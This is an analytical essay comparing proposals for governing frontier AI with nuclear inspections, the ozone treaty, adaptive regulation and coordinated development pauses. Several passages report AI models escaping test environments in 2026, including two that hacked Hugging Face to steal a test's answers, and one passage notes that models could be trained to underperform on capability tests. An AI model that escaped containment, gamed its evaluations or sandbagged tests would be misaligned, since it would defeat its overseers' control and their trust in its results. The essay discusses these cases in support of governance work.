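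| 1978 | exporting countries publish common rules | India had tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful use | inspections become a condition of sale |
| May 1997 | IAEA board approves the model Additional Protocol | Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and North Korea had refused an inspection | wider declarations and access to undeclared places |

The IAEA's statute took effect just under 44 months after Eisenhower's speech. No country had to open all its nuclear material to inspection until the NPT took effect, more than 16 years after the speech. If an AI agency followed the same timetable from September 2026, it would start work in May 2030, and its main duties would begin in December 2042.

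Iraq was a member of the NPT and had passed IAEA inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had been working secretly on a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they had visited regularly. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two places where they expected to find evidence of undeclared plutonium. In response, the IAEA began in 1995 to use methods that its existing agreements allowed, such as testing dust for traces of nuclear material in places inspectors could enter. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provided in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge factories and related research, and inspectors can visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. But each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran has twice applied it and then stopped.

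States took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the new powers, so the founders of an AI agency should write broad inspection rights into its first treaty. They should also expect the most worrying work to be undeclared. Inspectors who examined only the models a company planned to sell could have missed the ones that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026.

Despite these failures, nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Inspections helped, though American security guarantees probably also persuaded countries such as Germany and Japan to do without a bomb.

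### Chips are easier to track than models

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are hard to make, and their production depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips. An agency could require owners to declare their chips and report transfers.

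The agency could also define a "significant quantity" of computing power, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The Nvidia H100, a common training chip since 2023, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 chips. That many chips fill a large data centre and are difficult to hide. But if training efficiency triples each year, the same capability would need about 3,600 chips two years later, whereas a plutonium bomb would still need kilograms of plutonium. The agency would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect ever smaller sites. It would also need technical ways to check what the chips were computing.

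The comparison is much weaker once training ends. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could judge how well a company protects its weights, but they could never certify that no other copy existed.

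Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a physical difference between civilian and military material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. The AI model that helps a student with biology homework may also be able to help a terrorist, and companies sell millions of people access to it. An AI agency would therefore interfere far more with ordinary business than the IAEA does.

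Companies do most of the leading work on AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and contrasts this with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. It concludes that regulators lack the computing power and expertise to evaluate models independently. An international agency could still inspect private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants, and each government is responsible for giving them access. For AI, finding enough people qualified to evaluate a frontier model would probably be harder than getting access to the companies.

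Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some still regard an AI catastrophe as speculation, whereas after Hiroshima nobody at the UN needed persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous. This disagreement may be the main reason an AI agency would be harder to found than the IAEA was.

### Who would run it, and with what leverage

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out an "IAEA for AI" in the Financial Times in 2026. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes it as a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. It would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A country that failed to qualify could presumably lose access to the best American models, or its companies could lose customers in member countries. OpenAI repeated the idea in September, as Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition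 on AI safety* reported just before the UN's annual meeting of leaders. Two days later Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

Altman's forum would work less like the IAEA than like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed after India's nuclear test and also makes access conditional on good behaviour. A few allied governments could start the forum without waiting for a global treaty, and no rival could veto a penalty. But its leverage would depend on the American lead. Leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind, so a country that lost access to American models could download slightly less advanced ones for free. The forum would also need China's cooperation to cover Chinese developers, the other large group at the frontier, and China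 is unlikely to submit its companies to American certification.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear system more closely by proposing an inspection agency separate from the treaty. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulators and help harmonise their rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would then bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The agreement targets hardware, where the nuclear comparison is strongest, because chips are physical goods that can't be downloaded. It would be less effective against countries that make their own chips, as China increasingly does, and a strict ban would give other countries a reason to try.

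Building on existing institutions would be faster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes already have some of the necessary staff, but the British and American ones can't demand access to a model, so governments would first have to change their laws. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also want limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. They argue that states could verify and report compliance and have it independently audited.

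"An IAEA for AI" can mean several quite different things, and academic typologies help to separate them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe four possible bodies. One would establish what scientists agree on, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to the technology, and the last would conduct safety research. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature the same year, in *International AI Institutions*, and found seven functions:

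- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- carrying out joint research
- distributing benefits and access

The IAEA combines several of these functions. It sets safety standards, promotes nuclear technology and carries out inspections. Its help with nuclear technology gave many countries a reason to join, and an AI agency with nothing to offer would be less attractive. But governments can agree on a scientific panel long before they agree on enforcement, and combining the two in one agency could delay both. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that states first sign a general convention, after which they could work out more specific commitments.

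### The bodies that exist

The UN has so far built mainly the scientific and political parts. An advisory body it set up in 2023 considered an AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. In September 2024 member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start work on a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline.

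The UN moved quickly by its standards, going from a mandate to a working panel in about 17 months. But the panel can only summarise evidence, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither deals with military AI or can demand access to a model. Chatham House thinks the UN's reliance on consensus also tends to weaken whatever its members agree on.

The network of AI safety institutes has more technical skill and fewer members. Governments launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, its members agreed to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor specific safety incidents. Members include the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China.

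In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and China's legislature ratified the founding agreement in November 2026. Li presented it as a way to coordinate standards and share the technology, especially with developing countries, but he did not propose inspections. The organisation could still matter for safety, because governments that dislike American leadership might accept common tests from a body China helped to found. It could also lead to two incompatible sets of standards, with each side rejecting the other's certificates.

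The clearest official request for an agency like the IAEA came from Norway and Finland. On 21 September 2026 their leaders launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

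At launch, 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the statement, though reports differ on the number. The original list has 22 names because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, loosely counting the Commission's president among them. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The statement was still open for endorsement, so another country had probably joined overnight.

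By 22 September the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the two leading AI powers, the signatories can't inspect most frontier laboratories. They have one important source of leverage, because the Dutch government, which signed, controls exports of ASML's machines. But using it against the United States would seriously harm the signatories' economies and diplomatic relations, and the call doesn't suggest this.

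France held its own meeting in November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call and commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Britain may try next, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency.

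### Could rivals agree?

Chatham House argues that American and Chinese interests make enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. The United States is home to many of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to bind them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Recent American policy supports this view. In September 2025 the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

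Hostile governments have agreed on arms control before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together while they supported opposite sides in Vietnam. They cooperated because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and the treaty did not make either of them disarm at once. Washington and Beijing could also want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states, so they might accept an agency that inspected only other countries. But that agency would exempt the companies that build nearly all frontier models, and other countries would have good reason to object.

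The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are better precedents for binding the two leading powers. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left the gates without learning everything that happened inside. The START treaty of 1991 added limits and inspections for long-range weapons. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* suggests that the United States and China could verify the closure of a data centre in much the same way. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades before accepting them, so China's present refusal is not strong evidence of what it would accept in ten years.

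Inspectors can also protect secrets better than Chatham House's argument implies. In the early 1980s, countries with uranium centrifuges wanted the IAEA to confirm that their plants were not making weapons material, but feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked. They agreed on brief, unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, which were enough to check how operators had connected the machines. An AI agency might likewise inspect the size and security of a training run without taking the model's weights, though the methods for this are less mature.

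Other precedents are less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. START took nine years to negotiate, and its last successor expired in February 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits when their arsenals were roughly equal. China has refused to join their nuclear talks while its arsenal is much smaller, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to reject any AI agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

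In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their conclusion depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a race is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth only 2, because an uncontrolled model could also harm the winner, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing alone is worth 4, it should race whatever the other does.

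Inspections can make restraint rational even in the second case. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other state to join the race. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 from restraint if q is above one-third, so fairly weak inspections would be enough. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance might value racing alone at 100, and then q would have to exceed about 98%. The two governments' beliefs about what the winner would get therefore matter as much as the quality of the inspectors. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The model is consistent with this as long as the governments don't expect too much from winning.

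Chatham House suggests that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, and nuclear history partly supports this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could move that quickly because negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958 and already knew what they disagreed about. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The countries behind the September call could prepare for a crisis by drafting an agency's statute and inspection rules now, even if Washington and Beijing are not yet interested in signing them.

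## The Montreal Protocol and rules with built-in revision

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits far faster than governments widened nuclear inspectors' powers after Iraq, and the new limits bind every member. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it.

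### From the ozone hole to a treaty in force

Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, but later computer models suggested that ozone levels would change little for at least another decade. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 16 May 1985) showed that those models were inadequate, because springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen steeply.

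Governments had adopted a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, two months before the paper, but it limited no chemicals. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989, about 43 months after the paper. Founding the IAEA took almost exactly as long, but its main inspection duties came more than 12 years after it was founded. The Protocol's first limit, a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, began six months after the Protocol took effect. The Nordic countries had proposed international controls on CFCs in 1983, so it took about six years to get from the first proposal to the first duty.

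When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The original text required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, according to BuildingGreen's *Faster CFC Phase-out*.

### Adjustments and amendments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) provides two ways to change its rules. An amendment can add new chemicals or institutions, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, usually through their parliaments. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers and needs no ratification.

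Members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, the adjustment passes with the votes of two-thirds of the countries present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It binds even countries that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice unless the decision sets another date. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a country that could lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

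The table compares two adjustments with two amendments. The cuts apply to developed countries and start from 1986 levels.

| Change | Agreed | In force | Time taken | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months | CFCs cut by 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months | CFCs cut by 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 |
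| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 months | more chemicals, and a fund for developing countries |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26 months | limits on HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs |

The figures for the London adjustment come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same governments agreed on the adjustment and the London Amendment at the same meeting, so comparing the two is fair. The adjustment bound every member after eight months. The amendment took 25 months to enter into force, and only 65 countries had ratified it by July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate. Ten years after its adoption, 175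 of 198 members have ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Even an adjustment is slow compared with AI development. Counting the six months' notice, the London adjustment took at least 14 months to go from proposal to binding limit, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow about tenfold.

### Science, trade and money

Since 1990, members have had to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The panels study technology and costs as well as the atmosphere, so delegates learn which substitutes are ready. The London adjustment scheduled a review for 1992 with the stated aim of speeding up the cuts, and the Copenhagen adjustment followed that November.

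Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. It could avoid the bans by submitting data showing that it met the protocol's limits. A member that has not accepted the limits on a newer group of chemicals counts as a non-member for trade in that group, which puts pressure on countries that are slow to ratify.

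Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* also created a Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 41% to 57% of what the treaty's own experts had said was needed, based on estimates in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

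Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. They can also check one another's reports against atmospheric measurements. At the November meeting they discussed a mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and asked their scientists to investigate.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the science was settled, so disagreement about how dangerous AI is does not by itself rule out a similar treaty. Those governments could start with modest limits because later measurements would show whether ozone levels were still falling. Nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic AI risk. Testers can measure what a model can do, but experts who see the same results still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

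The lack of substitutes is a bigger obstacle. According to the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary note, a phase-out suited HFCs because many of their uses had substitutes. Chemical companies could also sell the replacements for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. An AI company that gives up its most capable model has nothing equally capable to sell instead. Partial substitutes can address particular dangers. For example, MiniMax released a public version of its M4 model without some risky abilities.

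The greatest difference is that frontier AI, unlike refrigerants, may give its owner military and economic power. A government that expects AI to decide future wars is unlikely to let other countries vote on limits to its AI. It could refuse to join or, under rules like the Protocol's, leave with a year's notice after being bound for four years. Trade limits would not help much if that government were American or Chinese, because the remaining members would lose access to its country's models and chips.

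Weighted voting might reassure powerful countries. Until the London Amendment, the two-thirds majority needed to pass an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could count computing power instead. American companies own most of the leading AI chips, so this would give the United States a veto but probably not give China one. Giving both countries a veto would be more realistic, but every adjustment would require two rivals to agree.

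Adjustments would work better in a narrower agreement, where they could change, for example, a compute threshold for reporting or the deadline for disclosing an incident. Drafters should define the covered models broadly from the start, so that later updates count as adjustments. Negotiations over HFCs took seven years, partly because the original treaty did not cover them.

### Planned adaptation in American regulation

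National legislators can also build revision into a rule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched US federal regulation for examples. To qualify, a programme needed an advance commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

They found 11 candidates in a 1996 summary of reports from nearly 40 agencies and 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, then added nine government-wide initiatives. They dropped more than half of these 32 because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the plan or that the plan had affected the substance of any rule. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. For example, the highway safety agency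 published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had revised as a result.

Only five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how common planned adaptation is, but it is a low number for a search that was looking for examples. McCray and colleagues found that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, which worried about looking indecisive and about the cost of reopening old rules. All five programmes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and the FAA decides how to respond to its recommendations.

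Current AI laws are incomplete by this definition. California could easily end up receiving yearly advice on its thresholds without changing them, and the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to revise the compute threshold through delegated acts.

### Reviews, expiry dates and sandboxes

Periodic review has worked fairly well for American air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. It often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. But it completed reviews for all six, tightening some limits and relaxing others. Congress also funded ten years of research on airborne particles in time for the coming reviews. As evidence grew, officials moved from measuring mainly visible smoke to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across, and then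 those under 2.5. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI tests, because METR's time horizon would double almost 14 times between reviews.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to reconsider the law, but it can also end a useful one by accident. The US government's authority to enforce security rules at high-risk chemical plants expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. Officials lost the power to inspect about 3,200 sites, though Congress had never decided they were safe. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency powers better than basic safety duties, for which a compulsory review is less risky.

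A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a new product on real customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. The sandbox therefore seems to have helped start-ups, but the finding doesn't show that it protected customers. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, in *Agile AI governance*, cite sandboxes and Singapore's testing pilots as proof that policy can keep up with AI, but they give no figures on harm prevented. A sandbox would suit a medical chatbot whose mistakes a supervising doctor could catch, but not a model that could break out of it, as several did from test environments in 2026.

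### A capability test that changes every quarter

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI controls quarterly or twice a year, and agree in advance on triggers that automatically tighten them. Nobody has tested this framework. Hassabis's standards body would renew its tests about as often. The main legal difficulty is letting experts update a test without giving them the power to change the law.

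Suppose Congress wants stronger safeguards on any model that solves practical virology problems better than a typical specialist. The statute fixes that comparison as the standard, and a panel of independent scientists writes 200 new questions every quarter. The panel gives the questions to specialists and to the models, with the models' safeguards switched off. The panel may set the threshold anywhere from 80% to 120% of the specialists' average score. A developer cannot release a model that scores above the threshold until outside testers confirm that its safeguards resist attack.

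In January the specialists average 40%, so the threshold must lie between 32% and 48%. By April some of the questions have leaked into training data, and the panel replaces them all. The new questions are harder and the specialists average 30%, so the threshold must lie between 24% and 36%. The legal standard is still the ability of a typical specialist. A developer whose model scores 33% in April may pass or fail depending on where in that range the panel sets the threshold. With 200 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by six percentage points either way, so the statute should allow a second test for results near the threshold.

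A developer could challenge the test in court by arguing that the panel had gone outside its range, ignored evidence or treated a rival more gently. A public-interest group could argue that the test was too easy, but in an American court it would first have to show how the test had harmed its members. Someone would probably also argue that Congress had given away too much of its power. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against the air-quality standards, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, because the statute gave the agency a clear enough principle to follow. A panel of outside scientists would be more vulnerable to the argument than an agency, so a government official should formally adopt each test.

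Most lawsuits last longer than three months, so the panel would usually have replaced a test before a judge ruled on it. American courts can still hear such a case if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for review. But a developer waiting to release a model needs a faster answer, so the statute could give a specialised tribunal 30 days to decide. Its judges could read the secret questions in a closed hearing.

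Officials could press the panel to choose questions that a disfavoured company's model answers unusually well. Panel members who hoped for a job at that company could choose questions its model answers badly. Drawing the questions at random from a much larger bank, and giving every frontier model the same set, would make both harder. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test deliberately, or rush out a release on 31 March to avoid the April test. Retesting models already released would discourage the rush, but only for models whose weights are not public.

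### Certainty for companies and courts

Frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps disrupting their plans. They also ask whether it is fair to enforce a rule that officials may soon relax. Under the ozone treaty, governments agreed in June 1990 to give CFC producers in developed countries until 2000, then moved the date to 1996 just 29 months later. A factory built to run until 2000 lost four years of sales. But the limits on CFCs kept getting stricter, so companies that had invested early in substitutes benefited. AI thresholds could become stricter or looser, which would make such investments riskier unless the statute also fixed the direction of change for particular dangers.

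Courts would have less trouble with revisions, because a judge can apply the test that was in force when a company released its model, just as tax courts apply the rates for the year in question. The regulator would have to keep every version of the test and record exactly when each one applied.

Developers would still face some uncertainty, because training a frontier model takes months and the test it must pass may not have been written when training starts. The statutory range limits how far the threshold can move relative to specialists' scores, but investors will still want compensation for the risk. Requirements that developers must build into data centres or security systems should therefore change less often, perhaps with a year's notice. The test questions can change every quarter, since developers have no legitimate need to know them in advance.

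## Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

Regulators can narrow the gap between rules and models by revising the rules faster, for example by changing a test every quarter. Developers could also narrow it by slowing down. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement among developers or states. Most of its supporters want the ability to slow down when a danger appears, not a permanent ban. Biologists agreed to a similar pause in the 1970s.

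### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Other work in molecular biology continued.

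In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money. The NIH began to relax the rules a few years later, as evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

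As far as anyone knows, researchers in open laboratories kept to the pause. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants. They had no products to sell, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in April 1976. The pause covered only a few named experiments and had a clear end point. Compliance weakened once there was a prospect of profit. In 1977 a Californian university team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons, which the pause did nothing to stop.

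Frontier AI developers have private money, large sales and investors who expect growth, so no funder can discipline them as the NIH disciplined universities. The one thing that makes coordination easier is that there are far fewer of them than there were DNA laboratories.

### From a fixed pause to a conditional one

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Early signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that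 none could be confident the others would follow.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for technical research but less convincing for government, since legislators could have used another six months even then.

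The letter fixed the length of the pause but did not tie it to any particular danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a pause that would begin only when tests found one:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
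3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, while a third party supervises.
5. Work resumes once the models pass a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers would also have to restrict access to similar models already in use, so they could not publish the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a result must be or which models count as "similar". Depending on those definitions, a failed test could stop one project or most of the industry.

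They describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of each version's risk of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The exception is his comment on a legal duty, which concerns a statute from Congress.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who enforces it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | public pressure | nobody | low |
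| Agreement | a contract among developers | the developers, through penalties | high |
| Shared auditor | each developer's contract with the same auditor | the auditor | moderate |
| Legal duty | legislation | a regulator | largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the best realistic option, and eventually wanted a legal duty to pause. A single auditor that ran the same tests on every developer would also make the scheme harder to abuse. A developer that was behind might welcome a pause to catch up, and one that was ahead might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals.

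### The calls of summer 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead recounts that the company wanted laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

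The next month, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

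On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that people would need to control how fast automated AI development advances. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

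The careful wording let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary, but it drew criticism from people who wanted the statement to go further. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz defends the ambiguity as necessary to get so many senior signatures. An early count in the same article suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatures are therefore better evidence of the views of the companies' senior researchers than of their workforces.

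### The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework

On 3 September 2026, Bores and the other sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it together, and third parties would be able to verify it. They would keep cooperating until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, though the lawmakers did not suggest how to measure either. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the call came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

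The closest thing to a reply from the laboratories came nine days later, when Amodei published his essay. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed its direction within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
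- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

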